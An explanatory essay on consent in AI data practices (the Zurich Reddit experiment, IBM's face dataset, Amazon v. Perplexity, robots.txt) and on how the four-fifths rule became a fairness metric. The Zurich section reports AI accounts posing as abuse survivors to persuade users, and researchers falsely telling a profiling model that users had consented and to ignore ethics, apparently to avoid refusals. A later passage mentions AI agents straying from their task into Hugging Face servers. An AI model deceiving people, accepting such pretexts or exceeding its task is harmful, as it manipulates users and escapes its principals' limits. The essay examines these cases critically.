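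The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. People have to do something to give it, so silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count. They can withdraw it at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing. But consent is only one of the GDPR's grounds for using personal data, so using data without it is not automatically illegal. A company can sometimes rely on its "legitimate interests" instead.

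For philosophers, consent changes what other people may do. Only the owner's agreement distinguishes a guest from a trespasser. Pozen and Levinson (2026) quote the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd, who writes that consent "alters the obligations and permissions" that make other people's actions right or wrong. On this view, a person can release others only from duties owed to that person, and only for the act agreed to. A tenant who invites a friend to dinner has not allowed the friend to read the tenant's diary, and cannot allow the friend to read a neighbour's. Philosophers disagree about whether consent is a state of mind or something a person has to communicate, and a ticked box or a licence records at most the communication.

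Machine-learning researchers have often treated data as free to use if a program can download it and nobody has objected. Michael Zimmer criticised this habit in 2010, after researchers who had released students' Facebook profiles defended the release by saying the information was already on Facebook. Few researchers who use Reddit data seem to seek ethics review. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 study in which only 13.9% of the papers examined mentioned a term such as "institutional review board". Under an opt-out, people who have never heard of a dataset count as having agreed to be in it, although silence is not consent under the GDPR.

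### Consent after a lie

Most philosophers think a lie invalidates consent if the person would have refused had they known the truth. Ordinary people often disagree. *Commonsense Consent* (Sommers, 2020) tested more than two dozen scenarios, and most participants thought that someone could consent despite being deceived about a fact that mattered to them.

In one scenario, a customer buys something mainly to earn reward points for a trip and plans to give the item to charity. In one version, the clerk says the item is a bicycle when it is a camera. In the other, the clerk describes the item correctly but lies about the points. Participants thought the lie about the points mattered more to the customer, yet they thought the customer had consented more fully in that version. They seem to have judged consent by whether the customer got the agreed item, even if it was not what the customer wanted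 from the deal.

One explanation is that a lie defeats consent only if it concerns the "essence" of what the person agreed to. *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation* (2023) points out that this explanation is circular unless researchers can measure essence without asking about consent.

For *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), Arbel repeated the reward-points study with eight language models, including GPT-5 Chat and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model played the same 202 invented people, for a total of 1,616 judgments. Every judgment came from a fresh session, so a model could not compare the two versions of the story. The table gives average ratings on a scale of 1 to 7.

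| | Lie about the item | Lie about the points |
|---|---|---|
| How much the lie mattered, according to people | 5.46 | 6.31 |
| How much the lie mattered, according to models | 5.00 | 6.41 |
| How far the customer consented, according to people | 3.68 | 4.72 |
| How far the customer consented, according to models | 2.08 | 2.42 |

Seven of the eight models rated consent higher after the lie about the points, as people had. Arbel counts this as a successful replication because the ratings moved in the same direction. But people leaned slightly towards saying that the customer deceived about the points had consented, while the models' ratings were firmly against it. A company that used the models to predict whether its customers would feel they had agreed to something could easily get the wrong answer. The study may also have been in the models' training data, since Sommers had published the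 scenarios in an appendix.

People's feeling that they consented is a poor guide to whether their consent was valid. In *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*, Furth-Matzkin and Sommers found that laypeople, unlike people with legal training, thought a contract was binding even if the seller had lied about its terms, so some cheated customers don't complain. Users of an AI product who don't object to how it uses their data may simply believe that they signed away the right to object.

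### The Zurich experiment

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes their mind, they award it a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich replied to these posts with AI-written comments, using accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary members.

*Can AI Change Your View* (2025), a draft paper, describes the design. The team randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. Models wrote 16 possible replies, and another model chose the best in a knockout tournament. An account then posted that reply, typically after about 15 minutes.

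| Condition | What the model had to work with | Comments that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post | 17% | 12–23% |
| Personalised | The post and the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% | 13–25% |
| Community style | Training on earlier comments that had won deltas | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human members | – | 3% | 2–3% |

The draft's conclusion that AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones is less reliable than it looks. The team commented on 1,061 posts but analyzed only the 478 that were not later removed from the forum. A delta shows only that a poster acknowledged a good argument, and nobody checked whether the poster's opinion had changed a month later.

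In the personalised condition, a model inferred each poster's characteristics from their last 100 posts and comments. This was the most intrusive part of the study, and it produced almost no measurable benefit over the generic condition.

Some accounts posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. *How Far Did They Go* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments, which Reddit had allowed the moderators to release. The accounts claimed an identity or a personal experience in 43% of them.

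The draft states that the university's ethics committee approved the study. But a university spokesperson told 404 Media (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*) that the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to justify the method better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the team did not follow the last part of it, since the forum bans undisclosed AI comments. According to the moderators' announcement, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), the team also switched from arguments based on values to personalised ones without going back to the committee.

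The researchers told the profiling model that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data". None of the users had, and the model had no way to check. The researchers also told it not to worry about ethics or privacy, so they probably wanted to keep it from refusing.

The team told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, and the moderators told the forum's members on 26 April. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, calling it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". The university had formally warned the lead researcher, but it considered the risks minimal and suppressing the results disproportionate. Reddit banned the accounts and prepared legal demands. Within days the researchers decided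 not to publish, though copies of the draft still circulate. They later apologised to the forum's members, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

The researchers argued that the subject was important, that telling people about the AI would have made the study impossible, and that posters on this forum ask for arguments against their views. The last is their best argument, because someone who invites strangers to change their mind has agreed to some persuasion. But posters had invited arguments from other people, under rules that banned undisclosed AI. They had not agreed to let a program profile them or to read invented stories of abuse. The Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst told Horizons in *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that people who take part in a study provide a service and should know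 about even low risks.

The moderators accept some research without individual consent. They contrasted the Zurich study with one in which OpenAI tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum. The people who posted there had not agreed to that study either, but nobody manipulated them. The Zurich team had a committee's qualified approval to run a study, but not the agreement of the posters, the moderators or Reddit. The moderators say they would have refused.

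### Diversity in Faces

In January 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a set of annotations for about a million photographs of people. IBM wanted researchers to have more varied data because Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had found the year before that commercial gender classifiers made far more mistakes on women with darker skin than on men with lighter skin. IBM took the photographs from a public collection of about 100 million items that Flickr users had posted under Creative Commons licences, then recorded details such as the distances between facial features, skin colour, and estimates of age and gender.

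A Creative Commons licence lets other people copy and reuse a work on certain conditions. The photographer usually owns the copyright in a photograph and so gives the permission, while the people pictured may not even know that it is online. In March 2019 NBC News spoke to Greg Peverill-Conti, a photographer with more than 700 pictures in the dataset. He said that the people in them had no idea IBM was using their images this way.

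IBM replied that it had used only publicly available images and that anyone could opt out. According to NBC News, opting out was almost impossible in practice. IBM asked photographers for links to the pictures they wanted removed but had not published a list of the pictures it had used. Even when a request succeeded, IBM could not recall the copies that other researchers already held. Ryan Merkley, then chief executive of Creative Commons, responded that "copyright is not a good tool to protect individual privacy".

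Illinois regulates this kind of measurement under its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. Before a company collects a scan of someone's "face geometry", it must tell them in writing what it is collecting and why, and get a written release. Victims can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. The act does not treat an ordinary photograph as biometric data.

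Steven Vance, an Illinois resident who had posted a picture of himself and relatives on Flickr, sued IBM in 2020. IBM argued that the exclusion for photographs also covered information taken from them. That September a federal judge largely refused to dismiss the case, because measurements taken from a photograph can be a scan of face geometry even if the photograph is not. The GDPR similarly treats a photograph as biometric data only when someone processes it with technical means that allow or confirm a person's unique identification.

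Vance and another Illinois resident also sued Amazon and Microsoft, which had obtained copies of the dataset. In October 2022 a federal judge in Seattle ruled for both companies because too little of the relevant conduct had taken place in Illinois. The ruling therefore did not settle whether a copyright licence could substitute for the written release. The suit against IBM does not appear to have produced a final ruling on that question either.

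IBM had permission from photographers to reuse their pictures, but not from the people in the pictures to measure their faces, and the photographers could not have given that permission for them.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop for its user. The assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, and receives instructions on what to do next, according to the opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products could not use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the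 law at issue in the Hugging Face intrusion, and a similar California statute.

An earlier case seemed to favour Amazon. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that a platform could revoke a company's access even if users had willingly shared their accounts with that company, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). In March 2026 a district judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept the assistant out of customers' accounts. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that an agent's access could be illegal "even where the user has granted the agent permission". The appeals court suspended the order within days, and it never took effect (SiliconANGLE, *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon*, 2026).

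On 4 August the Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction. It held that it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", not Perplexity, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Ballard Spahr, explain that the court regarded the assistant as a tool. The court also thought an injunction would limit consumers' choices and hold back a new technology. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and lost again on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

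This does not mean that a user's permission overrides a website's refusal. A customer can let Perplexity see their order history, because the privacy at stake is theirs, but they can't release Perplexity from a duty it owes to Amazon. The court did not have to weigh the customer's permission against Amazon's refusal. It decided that only the customer entered Amazon's computers, so Perplexity did not need Amazon's permission under the CFAA.

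The ruling is also narrow. It concerns a preliminary order, and the court limited it to the facts of the case and did not settle what other laws might require of AI agents (Retail Insight Network, *US court overturns Amazon injunction*). The court emphasised that the assistant depends on directions from its user. That reasoning would be harder to apply to an agent that strayed from its task, as OpenAI's agents did when they entered Hugging Face. If a user asked an agent to buy coffee and it broke into a server, the user could not sensibly count as the person who broke in.

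### robots.txt

Amazon refused one company directly. Most websites instead rely on robots.txt, a text file listing the parts of a site that automated programs called crawlers should avoid. The engineer Martijn Koster proposed the convention in 1994, mainly to stop crawlers from overloading servers. Obeying it is voluntary, and under the technical standard published in 2022, the rules "are not a form of access authorization".

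The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access copy works for data mining, unless the owner has reserved their rights in an appropriate way, such as by "machine-readable means" for material online. Many publishers now use robots.txt files to reserve their rights.

Courts have been cautious about such signals. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German non-profit that had used one of his pictures to build a dataset. The picture agency's website prohibited automated copying in ordinary English. In December 2025 a Hamburg appeals court held that the prohibition was not machine-readable by the standards of 2021, when LAION copied the picture. The same month, a New York judge dismissed the publisher Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had bypassed a technical barrier by ignoring robots.txt. The judge compared the file to a sign asking people to keep off the grass. The New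 York ruling concerned a rule against breaking digital locks, so it did not decide whether ignoring robots.txt could be unlawful in other ways.

*Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, examined about 14,000 web domains that supply three widely used training datasets. In a single year, website owners used robots.txt to close off at least 5% of the text in C4, one of these datasets, and over 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4, and a site's terms often conflicted with its robots.txt file.

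These figures measure the wishes of website owners, who are often not the people who wrote the text. A forum's operator can forbid crawling even if its members don't mind it, or license their posts to an AI company even if they object. The figures also don't show that website owners consented before they added restrictions, because many wrote their files before they knew anyone would train a language model on their sites.

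### Consent at scale

Defenders of current practice argue that nobody could ask for consent from everyone whose words or faces end up in a large dataset. Even if a company could, people would probably click "agree" without reading. Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated in 2008 that an average American would need about 200 hours a year to read the privacy policy of every website they visited. A dataset limited to people who agreed might also leave out the groups IBM wanted to include.

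This is a serious argument for sometimes going ahead without consent, but it doesn't show that people have consented. Treating availability as permission blurs the two. A hospital may treat an unconscious patient because delay would be dangerous, but it doesn't record that the patient agreed. Developers who rely on the public value of their work could likewise say so, and others could then ask whether the value was large enough and the risks small enough.

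Asking for consent is also more practical than it can seem. In 2025 Alice Xiang and colleagues at Sony AI released FHIBE, a dataset for testing image systems for bias. It has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories, all of whom agreed to this use, received payment and can withdraw. It is about a hundredth the size of Diversity in Faces, so it would be too small to train a large model, but it suits testing, which was also one of IBM's aims.

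For experiments that depend on surprise, researchers can recruit people who agree in advance to some deception without knowing when. This could have worked on Reddit, though volunteers who expect a trick may be harder to persuade. The University of Zurich has said it will coordinate with online communities before future experiments. Consulting a community's representatives, such as moderators, is quicker than asking every member and could have stopped this study, but they can't waive another person's objection to being profiled.

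*Limits of individual consent and models of distributed consent in online social networks* (2022), by Juniper Lovato and colleagues, deals with the opposite problem, in which one person's agreement can expose others. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (2025) cites it among work on such experiments. Under distributed consent, a person's permission to share data depends partly on what their contacts have agreed to. A similar rule for photographs would have required IBM to consider the people in them as well as the photographers.

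### Breaches and mistranslations

IBM's dataset is the closest of these cases to a translation failure, though the failure is only partly demonstrated. IBM relied on a copyright licence and on the pictures' availability, and so it measured about a million faces. Under the test in the Illinois act, it would have needed written releases from the people in at least some of the pictures. But no court is known to have ruled that the act covered what IBM did, and IBM may have believed that it didn't need those people's consent, rather than that the licence supplied it.

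The Zurich experiment was a worse breach of consent, but it is a weaker example of mistranslation because the researchers knew that the posters had not agreed and falsely told the profiling model that they had. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, two courts disagreed about who had accessed a computer, and neither had borrowed a definition of consent from another field.

The Hamburg case shows that a refusal any person could understand may fail a technical test. This did not change the result, because the court held that LAION could also rely on a separate exception for scientific research. For a commercial developer without that exception, the wording of the refusal could decide the case, so for now authors and photographers who think a plain sentence is enough to refuse are at risk.

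## Disparate impact: how an agency's rule of thumb became a fairness metric

Many American employers use software to sort job applications. If the software rejects one race or sex far more often than another, the employer may have broken the law even if nobody meant to discriminate. Since 1978 federal agencies have used a rough calculation called the four-fifths rule to decide which hiring practices need a closer look. In 2015 computer scientists turned the rule into a formula they called "disparate impact", which programmers built into popular software. New York City now makes some employers publish a similar figure. In 2026 the federal government moved to withdraw the guidelines that contain the original rule.

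### The three stages of a claim

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) the Supreme Court extended the ban to practices that are neutral on their face. Duke Power had required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately kept out Black workers, and neither had much to do with how well people did the jobs. The company lost even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. Congress wrote this kind of liability into the statute in 1991.

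A claim now has three stages, which the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel summarised in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less disparate impact.

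Statistics matter mainly at the first stage, and even there they require judgement. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, give the example of hiring firefighters from across New York City to serve Brooklyn. A lawyer who thinks the process disadvantages women must decide whether to compare the firefighters with the population of the whole city or only Brooklyn. Some cases have failed because the plaintiffs chose too broad a population. The lawyer must also choose a statistical test, and two reliable tests occasionally disagree.

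A large gap in pass rates does not by itself decide a disparate-impact case. When New Haven held promotion exams for its fire department, 64% of white candidates passed the captain's exam, compared with 37.5% of both Black and Hispanic candidates. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit, and firefighters who had done well sued. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court agreed that the pass rates fell well below the agencies' 80% standard but ruled against the city. It held that the gap alone did not give the city strong reason to expect to lose a disparate-impact suit, since the exams were job-related and nobody had identified an equally good alternative.

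### What the 1978 Guidelines say

The 80% standard comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Four federal agencies adopted them in 1978, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. One was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. Under the Guidelines, the agencies "generally" regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact (another name for disparate impact) if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate.

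Under the same paragraph, a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer has discouraged some groups from applying. A larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant. In official answers to questions the following year, the agencies explained that the rule was "not intended as a legal definition" but was a practical way to keep their attention on serious discrepancies. Dan Biddle's *Adverse Impact and Test Validation* (2005) traces the 80% figure to a Californian advisory committee in the early 1970s, whose members compromised between 70% and 90%.

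Two invented employers illustrate why the exceptions are needed. The usual test for whether a gap could be due to chance divides the difference between two selection rates by its standard error:

*z = (p₁ − p₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )*

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the two groups' selection rates, *n₁* and *n₂* are the numbers of applicants in each group, and *p* is the selection rate for both groups combined. Since 1977, the Supreme Court has treated a gap of more than two or three standard deviations as suspicious.

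| | Men hired | Women hired | Ratio of rates | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small employer | 50 of 100 | 7 of 20 | 0.70 | 1.2 |
| Large employer | 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,500 of 10,000 | 0.90 | 7.1 |

The small employer fails the four-fifths rule, but hiring one more woman would have raised its ratio to 0.80. Even if men and women had the same chance of being hired, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in five. The large employer passes, although chance is not a credible explanation for its gap. If it had hired women at the same rate as men, it would have hired 500 more women. The Guidelines' exceptions allow an agency to drop the first case and pursue the second, but a program that only compares the ratio with 0.8 will flag the small employer and clear the large one.

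### The 2015 formula

Michael Feldman, Sorelle Friedler and colleagues introduced the metric in *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (2015). They wanted to detect disparate impact in an algorithm's results without having to examine the algorithm. Let *C* be the outcome, such as whether an employer will hire someone. *X* is 1 for members of the majority group and 0 for everyone else. By their definition, a dataset has disparate impact if:

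*Pr(C = YES | X = 0) / Pr(C = YES | X = 1) ≤ 0.8*

Watkins and colleagues trace how the wording of the Guidelines became this formula and object to most of the changes. The most serious is that the formula treats as a definition what the Guidelines describe only as something certain agencies will generally treat as evidence. It also leaves out the agencies, the exceptions, the employer's defence and the search for an alternative. Someone who computes 0.70 for the small employer can therefore report that its data "has disparate impact", though a court might dismiss the claim at the first stage.

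The formula also covers any favourable outcome, whereas the Guidelines cover selection for jobs. It is not always obvious which outcome is favourable. Watkins and colleagues give the example of bail, which does little for a defendant who can't afford it. The ratio also depends on which outcome the analyst counts. Suppose 98% of white applicants and 96% of Black applicants pass a background check. The ratio of pass rates is 0.98, which looks harmless, but the check rejects Black applicants at twice the rate of white applicants.

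The Guidelines treat each race, sex and ethnic group separately, while the formula has only two groups. Suppose an employer receives 100 applications each from white, Asian and Black people, and hires 50, 60 and 30 of them respectively. An analyst who combines the Asian and Black applicants gets a selection rate of 45% for that group, and a ratio of 0.90 to the white applicants' rate. Under the Guidelines, the same hiring decisions would clearly fail, because the Black applicants' rate is only half the Asian applicants' rate.

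The denominator also changed, from the highest selection rate of any group to the majority group's rate. If a hospital receives applications from 800 women and 200 men and hires 30% of the women and 50% of the men, the formula divides the men's rate by the women's, because women are the majority. The result is 1.67, which does not indicate disparate impact. The Guidelines would divide the women's rate by the men's and give 0.60. Title VII protects majorities as well as minorities, so the formula misses a kind of discrimination that the law covers.

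Finally, the formula treats the people recorded in the dataset as the relevant population. This leaves out people who never applied, even if the employer's requirements discouraged them. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the Supreme Court considered Alabama's minimum height and weight for prison guards, which would have excluded about 41% of American women and under 1% of men. The Court accepted these national figures as evidence because women who knew they were too short might not have applied.

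Watkins and colleagues suggest an easy partial fix, which is to divide each group's rate by the highest group's rate and report the lowest ratio. That would bring the formula closer to the four-fifths rule, but not to disparate impact as a court understands it. They therefore ask researchers to stop using the legal term for the metric.

The claim that only regulators use the four-fifths rule, and that the metric is irrelevant to a legal finding, is too strong, because the Supreme Court itself referred to the 80% standard in *Ricci*. The main point still holds, though, that falling below the standard does not by itself establish liability. Results on New Haven's exams fell far below it, and the Court still thought the city had little reason to expect to lose a disparate-impact suit.

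### Removing disparate impact

Feldman and colleagues also proposed a way to repair data. Suppose a woman who did better than 90% of women on a test scored 70, and a man who did better than 90% of men scored 80. Their method gives both the same score. Doing this for everyone gives men and women the same distribution of scores while keeping each person's rank within their own group. An employer who hires everyone above a cut-off will then hire both groups at the same rate.

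This works mathematically, but in 1991 Congress banned employers from adjusting the results of employment tests by race or sex. An employer that repaired its test scores to improve its ratio could therefore violate one part of Title VII while trying to comply with another. A vendor that secretly made such an adjustment might also face action from the Federal Trade Commission, which in its 2026 draft treats undisclosed steering of outputs as likely to deceive.

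Lawyers usually treat a low ratio as a reason to examine the test. The employer may be able to keep a test that predicts job performance but should replace one that doesn't. Changing the data until the ratio passes skips that examination.

### The metric in fairness software

A fairness toolkit is software that calculates measures of bias in a model's outputs. Watkins and colleagues, two of whom worked at a company called Parity, surveyed seven toolkits in February 2022.

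| Toolkit | Downloads | Name for the metric | Suggests an 80% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairlearn | 391,898 | Selection rate ratio | No |
| IBM AI Fairness 360 | 178,736 | Disparate impact ratio | Yes |
| Aequitas | 83,750 | Impact parity | Yes, for several metrics |
| pymetrics Audit-AI | 21,159 | 4/5 test | Yes |
| Salesforce Einstein | Not available | Disparate impact | Yes |
| Fairplay Mortgage Fairness Monitor | Not available | Adverse impact ratio | Yes |
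| H2O.ai | Not available | Adverse impact ratio | Yes |

Watkins and colleagues emphasise that people had downloaded these toolkits at least 600,000 times. But more than half of those downloads were of Fairlearn, which Watkins and colleagues praise for avoiding both the legal name and the threshold. The other three toolkits with available figures had about 284,000 downloads in total. Downloads are also a poor measure of the number of users, because automated systems often install the same software repeatedly.

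The tools' documentation is better evidence than their download counts. Audit-AI's introduction wrongly called a ratio above 0.80 "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". It also applied this threshold outside employment without warning that other rules might apply. Aequitas's documentation stated that an audit "will pass" if a group's figure was between 80% and 125% of the reference group's. Aequitas used this range even for false positive rates, which measure how often a model wrongly flags people, although the Guidelines concern only selection rates.

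One of IBM's tutorials applied the threshold to data on medical spending. Salesforce's example customer and Fairplay's target market were both in finance, where different discrimination rules apply. An H2O.ai blog post recommended disparate impact analysis "especially around intentional discrimination", although a disparate-impact claim requires no proof of intent. A paper on H2O.ai's methods, however, acknowledged that it was unclear whether the threshold suited other measures of fairness.

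People sometimes used the threshold even when a toolkit left it out. Watkins and colleagues found a data scientist who looked for a threshold in Fairlearn, found none, and took the 80% figure from IBM's toolkit instead.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test the tools every year for bias by race and sex, publish the results, and tell applicants that they use such a tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's first months.

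Under the city's rules, the auditor calculates the law's central figure, the "impact ratio", by dividing each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. This avoids the mistake in the 2015 formula's denominator. The auditor must also report ratios for combinations of race and sex, such as Hispanic women. But the law sets no minimum ratio, and it doesn't require the employer to fix a tool with a low ratio or show that the tool is related to the job.

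The study's 155 student investigators looked up 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Nobody can know how many of the roughly 95% without a posted audit were breaking the law, because the law does not cover every tool. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human decisions. Two employers could therefore use the same tool and only one of them would need an audit. An employer with no audit online may have no such tool, may have decided that the law does not apply to it, or may be hiding a bad result.

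Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may treat groups similarly, but employers with low ratios also have a reason not to publish, since a worker could use the audit as evidence in a federal claim. *Null Compliance* suggests that employers' discretion may explain the pattern. It also notes that employers and developers have strong incentives to aim for 0.8 to avoid scrutiny, although the city never adopted that number.

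The ratio itself has other weaknesses. Many hiring tools produce scores and leave the selection to the employer. For these, the city's rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median. In *Local Law 144: A Critical Analysis of Regression Metrics* (2023), Giulio Filippi and colleagues argue that this comparison can miss large differences elsewhere in the distribution. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and half of each group is above the median. The published ratio is a perfect 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 100 people, and 90 of them are men, women's chance of an interview is a ninth of men's.

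Small groups cause the opposite problem by producing false alarms. If each of the 14 combinations of race and sex had 20 applicants with the same 50% chance of selection, the lowest ratio would almost always fall below 0.8 through luck alone. The city lets auditors leave out categories that make up less than 2% of the data, which removes some false alarms but also hides outcomes for the smallest groups.

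New York's State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in a December 2025 audit. The city agency responsible had received two complaints in about two years, and the city's helpline had misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. Better enforcement would produce more audits, but the ratio still would not determine whether a tool is lawful.

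### The Justice Department's 2026 opinion

In February 2026 the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Justice Department whether disparate-impact liability was constitutional as the EEOC applied it. The Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the rest of the executive branch, answered on 9 June that it was not. The office argued that the Guidelines create liability without regard to an employer's likely intent, and so pressure employers to make decisions by race to avoid lawsuits. Its main example was New Haven's decision to throw out its exam results.

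The opinion keeps disparate impact but reinterprets it as a way to expose practices that probably involve intentional discrimination. Workers would have to prove that the particular practice caused the gap and identify an alternative that works equally well with less disparate impact. Employers would only need to show that the practice was a rational way to serve a valid business purpose. Tests, background checks and similar requirements would be presumed to be job-related.

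Existing law already largely requires proof of causation. The weaker burden on employers would change much more, because a company could probably defend an AI screening tool without careful evidence that its scores predict good work.

*Griggs* is an obstacle to this reading because the Supreme Court found Duke Power liable even though it accepted that the company had no discriminatory intent. The opinion's response is that there was at least a serious risk of such intent. Duke Power had segregated jobs and introduced a new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. Those facts are suspicious, but the Court did not base liability on hidden intent. It wrote that Congress had aimed the act at the consequences of employment practices, "not simply the motivation".

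The opinion's concern about employers managing their numbers applies more to the 2015 repair method than to the Guidelines. The repair method changes people's scores according to their group until the ratio improves. The Guidelines let an employer keep a practice with a low ratio if it validates the practice by producing evidence that it is job-related. Still, validation can be expensive, and a cautious employer might find it easier to adjust its hiring to keep the ratio above 80%.

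Former EEOC leaders, including former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a reply on 1 July. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), they argue that Title VII has never been limited to intentional discrimination, because the 1964 text also bans practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. They object that the opinion relies on Justice Antonin Scalia's concurrence in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined, and offers no evidence that the usual interpretation pushes employers into race-based decisions. They also describe disparate impact as one of the few legal checks on automated hiring.

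In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) adds that an AI system may reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't explain. The legal question is whether a screening tool measures what the job requires, which is as relevant to software as to a written exam. A strong argument against requiring evidence of intent is that a model can disadvantage a group through patterns in its training data that nobody chose or noticed.

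### The state of the rescission

The opinion does not bind courts, and workers can still sue under Title VII. But federal agencies have begun to act on it. OPM, the government's personnel office, removed references to the Guidelines from its own hiring rules, effective 31 July, but kept the requirement that hiring practices be job-related.

The EEOC plans to rescind the Guidelines in two parts. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026), an article from the law firm Ogletree Deakins, reports that the agency planned to issue a final rule on the interpretive parts in November 2026, effective January 2027. The EEOC would address the record-keeping requirements in a separate proposal open to public comment. The proposed rescission has since gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The EEOC does not appear to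 have published a final rule by early December.

Employers may lose from the rescission because they would still face disparate-impact claims from workers and state agencies but would no longer have federal instructions for validating a test. National Law Review advises employers to keep their validation records, partly because courts may continue to find the Guidelines' methods persuasive.

### The 80% threshold without its source

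If the EEOC rescinds the Guidelines as planned, fairness toolkits that flag ratios below 0.8 will keep doing so until someone edits them, but their developers could no longer cite current EEOC guidance as the reason. The Guidelines also contain exceptions for small samples and for smaller gaps that are still significant. Most of these toolkits never included those exceptions, so the 0.8 threshold could stay in use after the exceptions are withdrawn.

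The 0.8 threshold would keep some legal force elsewhere. The EEOC has said that its action would not affect how other agencies apply the Guidelines, and California's employment regulations have long adopted the 1978 text by reference. A developer could cite those rules for a hiring model in California, but not for a mortgage model in Texas or a medical model in France. For most uses, 0.8 would be only a conventional cut-off that the developer has chosen and should be able to defend.

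There is a good case for using the four-fifths rule as a simple screening test. Anyone with two percentages can compute the ratio, whereas a full legal analysis needs statisticians, lawyers and a study of the job. An agency with few staff can use the ratio to choose what to investigate, and a company can calculate it every week for a tool that changes often. The ratio also measures the size of a gap, which a significance test does not. If a national platform passes 50% of a million men and 49.8% of a million women, *z* is about 2.8, enough to look suspicious by the usual standard, but the ratio is 0.996 and few people would think the difference worth a lawsuit.

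This defence works only if people treat the result as a reason to look further. The small employer above would then be a false alarm that wastes some time. The large employer would still be missed, but reporting *z* alongside the ratio would catch it with almost no extra work. Toolkits encourage people to stop at the ratio when they describe an audit as one that "will pass" or call the metric "disparate impact". Fairlearn's name for it, "selection rate ratio", is accurate.

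### Reliance on the metric

Documented cases partly demonstrate the failure, since they show people treating the threshold as more than the Guidelines made it. Audit-AI presented a rule of thumb as a legal requirement, and Aequitas used it to give passing grades. At least one data scientist also carried the threshold from one toolkit to another.

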